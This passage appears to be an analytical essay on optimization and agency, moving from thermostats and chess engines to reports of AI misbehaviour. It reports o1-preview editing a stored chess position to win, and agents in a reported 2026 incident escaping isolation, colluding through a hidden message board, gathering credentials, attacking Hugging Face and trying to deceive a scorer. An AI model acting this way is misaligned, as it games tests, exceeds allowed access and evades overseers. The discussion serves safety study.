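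Predicting whether a machine would resist being switched off does not require settling who is right about belief. A machine with no beliefs in Searle's sense could still calculate that a certain action would keep it running, and then take that action. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett written for people who work on AI safety, recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it really is one. That is a better question, but a description that fits well in ordinary conditions can still mislead. Saying that a thermostat "wants the room warm" correctly predicts its behavior on most winter days, but it also wrongly suggests that the thermostat would try to do something about the lamp, as a person who wanted a warm room would.

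### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* sets aside the question of belief and distinguishes systems by how they arrive at their results. A *selection process* generates options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice at the end. If it rejects an option, it loses only the effort of checking it. A *control process* gets just one path through time. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns are possible afterwards.

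This difference explains some of the trouble with measuring optimization in bits. A selection process has a list of options and a way of scoring them, so we can compare its choice with a random one. For a control process, we have to decide what else could have happened, and perhaps also what the objective was, so the thermostat's score depended on the weather we assumed.

Demski goes through a series of examples:

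- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no means of acting on its surroundings.
- A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting errors.
- A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no part of it seems to contain a statement of its target.
- A guided missile can add a simple world-model that tracks the target's position.
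- A chess program has to play each game well from start to finish, which makes it a control process, but it chooses each move by searching through a great many.

He thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program. A powerful control process might push hard toward the wrong result without searching for a way to do so. He suggests it could do serious damage, though not by following an explicit plan to deceive people until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. He is cautious about this because he doesn't think anyone understands such systems well enough to be confident.

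A controller that does no search may still be a product of search. Natural selection shaped plants, and an engineer may try hundreds of values for the three constants in a PID formula.

Demski tries several ways to draw a precise line between selection and control and finds a problem with each. One is that selection has perfect information about each option, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a control process. Another is that only the final output matters in selection, while control has to perform well throughout. But natural selection is a clear case of selection, and it works on living things that have to survive in the meantime.

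By the end, he doubts that the distinction sorts systems at all, and thinks it may instead sort ways of analysing them. Someone who wants to know whether a chess program will beat a human opponent looks at it from outside, as a controller with one game to play, while someone who wants to know how it picks a move looks at the search inside. He says he is probably still somewhat confused about the issue. His doubt matters less for the thermostat, because it contains no procedure for generating and scoring alternatives, however one analyses it.

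### Searching the world or a map

Some readers who took up Demski's distinction suggested that controllers do search, but in the world instead of in a map. Someone looking for the heaviest rock in a garden could compare the rocks directly, or could weigh each one, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that. The spreadsheet takes work to make, but the person could use it later to find which rocks add up to a given weight, though not which rock is the most beautiful. On this view, a thermostat doesn't need to estimate the temperature a few minutes from now, because it acts on the temperature directly.

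Other commenters disagreed. One used Dennett's point about the water tank to argue that the thermostat does search a map, though one so abstract that it contains only two states, one to reach and one to leave. Another preferred to reserve the word "optimization" for computation that involves stored goals, a world-model and an active search for useful actions, and found none of these in a thermostat.

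"Search" seems to overstate what the thermostat does in either version. Someone who compares rocks handles several and keeps one, but a thermostat never tries 18 degrees and then 22 to find out which is better. The suggestion is right that the thermostat relies on the world for information when it acts, so the room has to get too cold before the device responds. Responding afterwards is good enough for most errors, but not for being switched off, because the device can then no longer correct anything. To protect itself, a machine that only reacts would need a reflex triggered by some earlier sign. Clams evolved such a reflex, which closes their shells at a touch, but nobody has built one into thermostats.

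### Upgrading the thermostat

Suppose an engineer adds an outdoor thermometer and a formula that forecasts the room's temperature half an hour ahead, then connects the switch to the forecast. The heater now starts before the room gets cold. The thermostat has gained a small world-model, which moves it from the amoeba's category to the cat's. It still has no search, because each forecast directly sets the switch.

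The engineer next programs the thermostat to plan. Every half hour, it lists the possible heating schedules for the next six hours, predicts the temperatures each would produce, and scores them for comfort and fuel. It then carries out the first half hour of the best schedule and starts again. With the heater either on or off in each of the twelve half-hours, there are 2¹², or 4,096, schedules, few enough for a cheap computer to check them all. This internal search puts a selection process inside the control process, so the thermostat would now count as an optimizer even under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use.

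A thermostat that plans can accept a worse temperature now to get a better result later. In an online exchange about whether a thermostat would gain anything from a model, one participant imagined a party whose guests will make the room 10 degrees too warm, in a house with no air conditioning. Suppose the thermostat's objective is to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Keeping the room at the right temperature until the party, then letting it get 10 degrees too warm, gives 0² + 10² = 100. Making the room 2 degrees too cold beforehand, so that it is only 8 degrees too warm during the party, gives 2² + 8² = 68. The thermostat should therefore let the room cool before the guests arrive. The other participant objected that a metal strip and a pair of contacts are all anyone needs, which is true for most rooms. Planning helps when the system can foresee a disturbance that it will be unable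 to correct once it happens.

The thermostat needs more than thermometers to predict a party. The first participant gave it a camera and an enormous computer, which learns from past readings, heater settings and video to predict the next reading and the next picture. It might learn that the room will be warmer an hour after cocktail glasses appear. The model then covers people and their habits as well as air temperature. This also helps with transfer to new situations, if the system keeps learning and sometimes tries schedules other than the one it considers best, to test its predictions about them.

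Even this thermostat would leave the room cold if someone put a lamp beside the sensor. It could learn from the video how the lamp affects the reading, but since its objective would still be the reading, it would use this knowledge to hold the reading closer to 20 while the room stayed near 16. To warm the room, the engineer would have to change the objective, perhaps by scoring schedules on an estimate of the temperature where people sit.

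None of these changes enlarges the action space, because every schedule is still only a list of times to run the heater. Dennett's enriched thermostat has a larger one, since it chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. It therefore needs a model of dealers and prices as well as of the room. Buying fuel also lets it keep its own heater supplied, which is a modest case of acquiring resources to keep a room warm.

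## The chess engine as search inside a fixed model

The planning thermostat compared 4,096 heating schedules and chose one. A chess engine plans in much the same way, except that an opponent makes every second move and tries to spoil its plan. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to do this when computers were still new. He thought chess was a good place to start because its rules sharply define both the legal moves and the ultimate goal, checkmate.

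His design represents the board as 64 numbers, one for each square, from −6 for a black king to +6 for a white one, with a further number for whose turn it is. Ten small programs work on these numbers:

- T0 takes a position and a move, and produces the position that results.
- T1 to T6 list the possible moves of each kind of piece, and T7 uses them to list every legal move in a position.
- T8 gives a position a score.
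- T9 compares the scores and picks a move.

T0 is a world-model, T1 to T7 define the action space, T8 supplies the objective, and T9 carries out the internal search. T0 to T7 are enough to play random legal moves. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. He put its chance of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at about 10⁻⁷⁵. Relative to random legal play, a win against Botvinnik is therefore worth about 249 bits of optimization power, all of which must come from T8 and T9.

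### Scoring a position

A chess program needs estimates because it can't follow every line of play to its end. If it could, it would find out whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with perfect play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and Shannon calculated that a game of 40 moves for each side allows about 10¹²⁰ lines. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

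The program therefore stops after a few moves and estimates how good each position is. Shannon gave an example formula. For each item below, the program subtracts Black's number from White's and multiplies the difference by the points shown, then adds the results to get the position's score.

| What the program counts | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
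| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns lose points because they are hard to defend. If White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +1.5. The king's value of 200 accounts for checkmate, since it outweighs everything else on the board.

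### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine positions that could result:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, +2 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, 0 | −6 |

The nine scores are invented, but the lowest scores for the three moves match those in an example of Shannon's. High scores are good for White, so the program assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. It then picks the move whose lowest score is highest, which is A. Move B could lead to the best position in the table, at +9, but only if Black blunders. This procedure is called *minimax* because it alternates between minimizing for one player and maximizing for the other. To look further ahead, the program calculates the value of each of the nine positions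 in the same way, using the positions that could follow it.

The program can reach the same choice by scoring only six of the nine positions. After calculating that A guarantees at least +1, it turns to B, where Black's first reply scores −7. B must be worse than A whatever the other two replies score, so the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +5, so the program checks the second, which scores −6 and rules C out. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and McCarthy, who later ascribed beliefs to thermostats, was one of the people who proposed it in the 1950s.

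The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it looks at B, then C, then A, each move turns out better than the one before, so it can't rule any out early and has to score all nine positions.

If each position has b legal moves and the program looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player), plain minimax scores about bᵈ positions. With 35 legal moves and four half-moves, that is 35⁴, or about 1.5 million. If moves are searched in the best possible order, alpha-beta reduces this to roughly b^(d/2), which here is 35², or 1,225. The exact minimum is 2,449, a little under twice that estimate. A program with good move ordering can therefore look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

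### How Stockfish does it

Shannon expected plain minimax to play slowly and badly. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes even at a millionth of a second each. The search would also stop at misleading moments. If it ended just after White had captured Black's queen, White would appear to be nine points ahead, although Black was about to take White's queen in return. Shannon suggested continuing each line until no important captures or checks were pending, and spending less effort on moves that looked pointless.

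Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, does both. It searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and so on, a method called *iterative deepening*. At each stage it searches important lines, such as those with checks, more deeply and cuts unpromising ones short. In deep searches by version 15.1, each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions by only about 1.5 on average. At that rate, a search 50 half-moves deep covers about 640 million positions, whereas plain minimax with 35 legal moves would cover about 10⁷⁷. The developers reported when they released Stockfish 18 that it could search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware and was stronger than any human even on old computers.

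Alpha-beta pruning skips only positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Stockfish also discards moves because they look bad, which is riskier because some of them are good. Its developers acknowledge that it can miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula like Shannon's but much more elaborate. Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, lists material (the pieces a side has), pawn structure, king safety and mobility among the formula's ingredients. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how the developers added a neural network in August 2020. A neural network is a program that calculates its output using numerical weights set by training. The developers trained this one on millions of positions already scored by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate in one step roughly what a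 search would have found.

According to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's documentation, the old formula was about 250 points weaker on the Elo rating scale. A player that far behind can expect to score about 19% of the points in a match. The developers removed the formula in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. For Stockfish 19, the latest major release, they used hundreds of billions of training positions scored by a network from the Leela Chess Zero project.

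Stockfish's neural network replaces only T8, the subprogram in Shannon's design that evaluates positions. An alpha-beta search still chooses the moves, whereas some other networks play well without any programmed search. In Shannon's formula, a score of +1 is the value of an extra pawn, but in Stockfish it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

### Searching as the test of an optimizer

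Shannon's design and Stockfish both meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because they search through legal continuations and their evaluation supplies an explicit objective. A simple thermostat meets only half of the definition. *Selection vs Control* points out that real thermostats represent their target explicitly but don't search for ways to reach it.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that being an optimizer depends on internal structure, so their verdicts differ from those of definitions that look only at results. Shannon mentions an impossible machine with a dictionary of all possible chess positions, roughly 10⁴³ of them, and the correct move for each. It would play perfect chess by looking up each position, so by any measure of results it would be at least as good an optimizer as Stockfish. But like Grace's robot with its if-then rules, it would do no searching.

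A system can also search well and get bad results. Suppose someone replaced a chess engine's evaluation function with a count of the engine's own pieces on dark squares. The engine would lose most of its games, but it would still be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

| System | Good results by the usual standard? | Recovers from disturbances? | Searches for an explicit objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
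| Simple thermostat | Yes | Yes, counting the room | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, counting the board and operator | Yes |
| Dictionary of perfect moves | Yes | Yes, counting the board and operator | No |
| Engine that searches for dark squares | No | Not toward a win | Yes |

Training Stockfish's network is a search through possible weights, so the training process is an optimizer. The network it produces only turns a position into a score. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes image classifiers, but that the classifiers are not, in general, optimizers themselves.

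In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why he and his colleagues chose a definition based on a system's internal workings. Two trained systems might behave identically throughout training but very differently in new conditions, because one searches for ways to achieve an objective and the other has learned rules of thumb. Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that training mostly selects for behaviour and that people knew little about how networks work inside, so it might be easier to predict what training will make a system do than how the system will do it. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behaviour, but replied that when several mechanisms produce the same behaviour, the system's later behaviour depends on which mechanism the training process favours.

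Chess illustrates his point. The engine and the dictionary might play the same moves for years. If someone then wanted a program that played to lose, they would only have to reverse the sign of the engine's scores, but they would have to correct about 10⁴³ entries in the dictionary. If the rule for how knights move changed, a programmer could rewrite T2, Shannon's program for knights, and the search would immediately use the new move. Stockfish's network would be less reliable until somebody retrained it, because it learned its scores from games under the old rules. So search makes it easier to transfer skill to new situations, but in these examples a person still has to tell the engine what has changed.

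### Useful means on the board

The engine's search can also find ways to win that its programmers never thought of. Many of these involve the same means that Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced AI to seek. The engine captures pieces and holds on to its own, which are its resources. It protects its king, because it can make no more moves after checkmate. It also seeks mobility, a wide choice of moves, and tries to limit its opponent's. Shannon's formula gives White a tenth of a point for each legal move it gains, and the same for each one Black loses.

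That formula is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because Shannon wrote the means into it by giving the program points for material. But he included its terms because experience of many games had shown that they help a player to win, and the search can override them when it finds something better. Shannon expected his machine to sacrifice a queen readily if checkmate followed within its computing limits. By his formula, the lost queen costs 9 points and the mate brings 200, so the line is worth +191, other things being equal. If the mate comes one half-move after the search stops, the program finds only the loss of 9 and keeps its queen, so material has become a substitute for winning instead of a means to it.

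Stockfish's network provides somewhat better evidence. The developers choose its inputs, such as which pieces are under threat, but training determines how much each input counts. They report that the engine's scores depend much less on material than they used to. The engine still does not give pieces away for nothing, because pieces usually help it win. The first networks may have picked up some of this from the old formula, since they learned from scores produced by a search.

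This is convergence only if different goals favour the same means. Extra pieces, mobility and a safe king would usually help the engine whether its objective were to force a draw, to promote as many pawns as possible, or to keep one particular knight on the board for 60 moves. They can even help a player who is trying to lose. In chess puzzles called *selfmates*, White has to force an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and usually needs far more pieces than Black to do it. Against a willing opponent, White could lose simply by giving pieces away. Shannon thought that the general principles of chess held only statistically, and that there were probably counterexamples to every one.

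He also describes an imaginary game between two players of unlimited intellect, for whom the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Such a player would have no reason to win a second rook if one were enough. Ordinary engines win more material than they need because they can't search to the end of the game, and the extra material protects them against whatever lies beyond their search. An engine with better foresight might therefore gather less spare material. This is harder to imagine in the wider world, where no planner could follow every possible course of events to its end.

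Chess is also unusually favourable to this kind of behaviour because anything that helps one side hurts the other, so limiting the opponent's options is nearly always useful. Shannon hoped that similar programs would one day design circuits and route telephone calls. Those tasks have no opponent to weaken, though they may involve competition for resources in some circumstances.

Even with these qualifications, the chess engine's play is the best reason to take it seriously as an example. It shows that, at least inside a game, a machine with only an objective, a model and a search can gather resources, protect what it needs to keep playing, and reduce an opponent's power, without emotions or any knowledge of itself.

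### What the programmers fixed

The engine does all this within limits that people set in advance:

- Rules: the program calculates the result of each move exactly, so its model of the board is never wrong in the way that a weather forecast can be. The official Stockfish plays only standard chess and forms of Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Other variants need a modified program. If Stockfish 19 receives an invalid position, it prints an error message and shuts itself down.
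- Legal moves: the search can find a surprising sequence of moves, but it cannot add a new kind of move to the list.
- Opponent: minimax treats the other player as someone who will always choose the reply that the engine's own scores rate as worst for the engine.
- Objective: people decide what counts as winning and how to train the network that estimates the chances of it. Stockfish 18 can adjust its estimates using patterns that it finds during a search, but this doesn't change what it is trying to estimate.
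- Stopping time: the user or the game clock determines how long the search can last. In one of their standard tests, the developers give Stockfish 10 seconds for the whole game and an extra tenth of a second for each move.

Shannon thought his machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so only a better program could improve its play. He considered a second program that would adjust the formula based on the results of past games, but knew of no practical way to do it. Stockfish improves through a process outside the playing engine, in which its developers propose changes and measure the effect of each one, typically over tens of thousands of games.

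Stockfish generally plays better with more processor threads and more memory, so both help it win, as an extra rook does. But the user decides how much of each it gets, and no legal chess move can change that or affect the computer's power supply.

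## What a search can reach outside its task

Suppose an engineer gives the chess engine a way to protect its power supply. She installs a motor that clamps the plug into its socket, and changes the program so it can play each legal move with or without turning on the motor. In a position with 30 legal moves, the engine now has 60 options. However deeply it searches, it still won't score a move higher for clamping the plug.

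### Why a deeper search doesn't help

Let s be the position on the board, a an option, and M(s, a) the position that the engine's model predicts after that option. The evaluation function gives each position a score, V₀(s), from the point of view of the player about to move. A search d half-moves deep then computes:

> V_d(s) = the maximum, over all options a, of −V_{d−1}(M(s, a))

The minus sign appears because whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. Now compare a knight move without the clamp and the same move with it:

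1. The engine describes a position by the pieces on the 64 squares and a few facts such as whose turn it is. This description has no entry for the plug.
2. The model therefore predicts the same position for both versions of the knight move.
3. The same position gets the same evaluation, so the two versions tie in a search one half-move deep.
4. If scores at one depth depend only on the position, so do scores one half-move deeper, because the formula uses nothing else. The two versions therefore tie at every depth.

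A faster computer may score the knight move more accurately, but it changes both versions' scores by the same amount. The engine has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by taking the first option in its list. If the clamped versions come first, it will clamp the plug in every game, and it will stop doing so if the engineer reverses the list.

The engineer adds a cleaner to the model. The cleaner has a 10% chance of pulling out an unclamped plug during the game, in which case the engine loses. Suppose the engine scores options by its chance of winning and wins 90% of the games in which it keeps running. The knight move then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without the clamp and 0.9 with it. The engine now clamps the plug after looking just one step ahead, using the same search as before.

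The objective matters too. If the operator always resumes an interrupted game from the same position, a power cut does not lower the score, and both versions score 0.9 again. If the model included a cleaner who arrived at six o'clock, even an engine without a motor might choose a quick win over a slower but otherwise safer one. A short list of permitted actions therefore gives only incomplete protection when the model is broad.

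This argument covers only programs that score options by a model's predictions. A program could instead score them by recorded results. If it played 1,000 games each way, it would win about 810 without the clamp and 900 with it. A program that favoured whatever had won more often would start clamping its plug, even though it had no representation of the plug, the cleaner or itself. But it could learn this only if someone restored the power after each interruption and the program recorded a loss, so it could learn nothing from a permanent shutdown.

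### Solving a problem and steering the surroundings

In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Skalse gives an example of a system that solves a computational optimization problem without pushing its surroundings in any particular direction, and an example of the reverse. If someone connected a linear-program solver to the controls of a simulated world, there would be no reason to expect its answers to push that world in any particular direction, unless they connected it in an especially creative way.

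Skalse's opposite case is a simple learner that keeps a table with a number for each action in each situation. It raises or lowers the numbers according to the rewards that follow, and usually takes the action with the highest number. In time it reliably steers its environment, but he says it runs no internal optimization algorithm. The learner doesn't predict what any action will do, though one could call picking the largest number a tiny search.

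Applying the distinction to the devices discussed so far gives this table:

| System | Solves a computational optimization problem? | Steers its surroundings? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-program solver | Yes | No |
| Table-based learner | No | Yes, its simulated world |
| Simple thermostat | No | Yes, the room |
| Chess engine analysing a position | Yes | No |
| Chess engine whose moves an operator plays | Yes | Yes, the board |

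Skalse criticizes a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", software meant to answer questions instead of acting on its own. In the passage, such software comes upon a plan to acquire computers and eliminate people. When the software plans its search, it has to decide which areas to explore, what data to gather, and how to use its computing resources. It looks for a plan that meets an internal criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. Skalse accepts that powerful software would probably organize its own computation well, but he has seen no good argument that it would therefore start acting on the world.

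Stockfish already plans its search to a modest extent, deciding which lines to examine first and how deeply. However well it does this, its options are all lines of chess. A planner could rank a plan to get more computers highest only if it considered such plans and could predict both what extra hardware would do and how people might interrupt its work. Bostrom's scenario could happen with software that had these abilities, but making a search more sophisticated does not add them, so Skalse is right that the passage leaves out a step.

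### Replies to Skalse

One of the readers who saw no sharp line between the two kinds of system argued that a running solver is always an arrangement of matter that corresponds to the mathematics, not pure mathematics. In this reader's view, the solver is therefore always optimizing its physical surroundings, and only the designers' guardrails keep it to a narrow part of them. Those guardrails might fail through side effects or because the task gradually expands.

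Skalse had expected this objection. He answered that any solver can be described this way, but that the description is often misleading. He thought people should examine how far a particular system's effects extend beyond its task rather than assume the answer. Another reader added that every running computer changes its surroundings somehow, but optimizes them only if it systematically brings about a certain state. That seems correct, since a chess engine running at full power warms the room but doesn't choose moves for their heat. The physical objection shows that a solver has effects outside its task, but one still needs a reason to think those effects influence which option it picks.

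One reader gave such a reason by describing a program that searches through other programs, predicts which will answer a question soonest, and runs that one. A candidate might affect the outside world in a way that got it more hardware, and the first program might choose it for its speed. Skalse replied that this depends on the design. The reader agreed, and said the problem would go away if the program optimized a fixed formula for estimating speed instead of speed itself. A formula that covered only the candidate's own calculation would give no credit for extra hardware, just as the first chess engine gave none for the clamp. Even a program that optimized speed itself would have to predict how a candidate would get the hardware before it could rate that candidate the fastest, which takes a much broader model than comparing methods of calculation.

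Training could also turn a solver into a system that acts on its environment. One reader conceded that a solver won't generally rewrite itself this way, but pointed out that a training procedure can change it from outside. He thought it very likely that training would often produce a solver first and the other kind of system later. Skalse agreed with all of this. The training argument is a better reply than the physical objection because it involves a process that could make the change, though whether training does so depends on what it rewards. The training of Stockfish's network rewards accurate scores for positions, so it doesn't favor any other behavior.

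Rohin Shah suggested that an optimizer's knowledge of the environment is what matters. His example is a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. If someone could write a formula describing how the world works, and used an extremely powerful solver to find actions that would achieve some goal, the result would look like an optimizer that steers its surroundings. Another reader asked what Shah would call a solver that found the plan but did not carry it out. Shah was unsure, but thought it would feel more like a problem-solver.

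In Shah's example, the same solver could work on a chess puzzle and then on a formula describing the world. Its plan for the second problem might include disabling an off-switch, if the formula covered switches and disabling one would help achieve the goal. The solver itself would do nothing to stay on, and someone could unplug it as soon as it printed the plan. The danger would come from people or machines carrying out the plan.

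Another argument in the thread is about what people will want to build. A system that finds a cure for cancer would be more useful if it could also predict the treatment's side effects, its cost, and whether patients would accept it. A model that broad might soon include the system itself and the fact that shutting the system down too early would prevent the cure. Skalse found it plausible that such a planner would behave like an optimizer of its environment, and said this was compatible with his point. He also suspected that an AI that leaves itself out of its model might be easier to build than one that includes itself.

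One participant disagreed about the last point, arguing that a system good at recognizing patterns might notice that its own reasoning works like that of the AI systems it has read about, and infer that it is one of them. He hoped programmers could keep information about the system's reasoning separate from information about the world, but he didn't know how, and worried that doing so might damage the reasoning. The argument from usefulness is a good reason to expect broader models, but it is a forecast about what people will build, so a stronger chess engine provides little evidence for it.

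### The evolved radio

An experiment with electronic circuits shows what can happen when a search scores its options in the physical world. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to reach 25,000 cycles a second without one, using ten transistors on a board whose connections a computer could change in less than a millisecond.

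The computer ran an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many designs, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. It set up each design on the actual board and measured the output 20 times over about two milliseconds. Designs scored higher for a strong output at a steady frequency close to the target. In earlier trials, Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, but transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so the algorithm had nothing to build on. He therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise.

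Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that the signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had provided one. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes that Bostrom has alluded to the story.

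The successful oscillators relied on their surroundings too. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%. The circuits did not oscillate in a simulation that included the stray electrical effects Layzell expected. Some circuits in earlier experiments had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

Bird and Layzell argue that it would be practically impossible to get such results in a simulation, because the experimenter decides in advance how the simulated surroundings can affect the circuit. For example, a search in a simulation without radio waves could not have found a radio. Their argument is similar to the one about the chess engine and its plug.

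This experiment supports the readers who raised the physical objection. A simple search with no world-model used parts of the laboratory that its designer had not thought about, because he scored designs by what happened on a real board. But the search had no foresight. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, apparently because they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their power supply. They worked again when the computer set them up afresh, whether the iron was on or off. Neither the circuits nor the algorithm did anything to prevent such disturbances. A circuit that could have prevented one would have scored no higher unless the disturbance had come during those two milliseconds.

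### Language models playing against Stockfish

In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI, told seven language models to win a chess game against Stockfish. Language models are trained on large amounts of text, and some of these had also been trained by trial and error to reason through problems. TIME, which reported the study before its publication, describes the task as seemingly impossible, since Stockfish was much stronger than any of the models. The researchers gave each model a scratchpad for its reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), they also let the models enter moves through a command line, so a model could act on the computer outside the game.

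Palisade ran hundreds of games with each of seven models, and two of them tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers. OpenAI's o1-preview tried in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then altered the computer's record of the position to give itself a dominant advantage, and Stockfish's side resigned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after hints.

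Stockfish is far better at chess than o1-preview, and both had the objective of winning. If strength of search were enough to make a system reach outside its task, Stockfish would have been the more likely one to cheat. But in Stockfish's model, the position can change only through legal moves, while o1-preview could also alter the data that stored the position on a computer. o1-preview had been told to win at chess and had to infer that it should keep to the rules, which programmers had built into Stockfish's list of moves.

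The percentages are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling users, so repeating the test might give different results. In preliminary tests, o1-preview had cheated more often. Palisade left those results out of the final study because the rate later fell, possibly after OpenAI tightened its restrictions. The newer models o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all. Heavy demand made R1's service unstable during the study, so the researchers could not give it as much reasoning time as o1-preview.

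*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that Palisade's design puts honesty in conflict with achieving the goal. A model that played honestly was almost certain to lose, so the study doesn't estimate how often these models would cheat in a game they could win. Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, objects to TIME's claim that the models could develop deceptive strategies without explicit instructions, because she thinks it implies that they had acquired a basic form of consciousness. The result doesn't depend on consciousness, since a system could alter a stored position to win a game whether or not it experienced anything.

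The study is also not evidence that the models protected themselves, because they tampered with a game and nobody was trying to switch them off. Fortune reports that the researchers did not think cheating at chess meant machines were about to take over, though they concluded that making AI agents safe remained an unsolved problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, much more capable agents reached much further outside their task. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure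 and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

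Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. As in the chess study, the agents were unlikely to succeed by honest means.

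The agents soon found a way to obtain flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from reading about ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the agents got the flags, so these efforts did not improve their scores.

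Stockfish's model does not include the arbiter of a game. The agents' reasoning covered the scorer, the paper that described it, the computers around them and other agents who might help. This gave them many more ways to pursue a good score than the task's designers intended. It also let them try to satisfy a check that did not exist, a kind of mistake that Stockfish cannot make about the rules of chess.

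Some of the agents' behaviour resembles the search for resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login credentials that might be useful to the group. Deliberate reasoning about useful means may not fully explain this. OpenAI also trains models to work with other agents, and it believes the unauthorized communication began when behaviour from that training carried over to tasks that agents were supposed to do alone.

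The evidence on self-preservation is different. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some crashed or ended their own runs in the process. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, often looking for those with little computing budget left. One agent declined a risky experiment after writing that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task.

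This is consistent with the argument for self-preservation, which says an agent has reason to keep running only as far as that serves its goal. An agent near the end of its budget, with an answer it expected the scorer to reject, had little to lose. OpenAI's summary describes agents repeatedly getting around restrictions, including after a repair that wiped an earlier message board, but not any agent trying to prevent its own shutdown.

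OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found that at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part, although they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An agent that can reach outside its task may do so much more often in some settings than in others. In an evaluation that OpenAI created after the attack, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

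OpenAI asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, Fortune (2026) reports, and it could remove non-public information from their account. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

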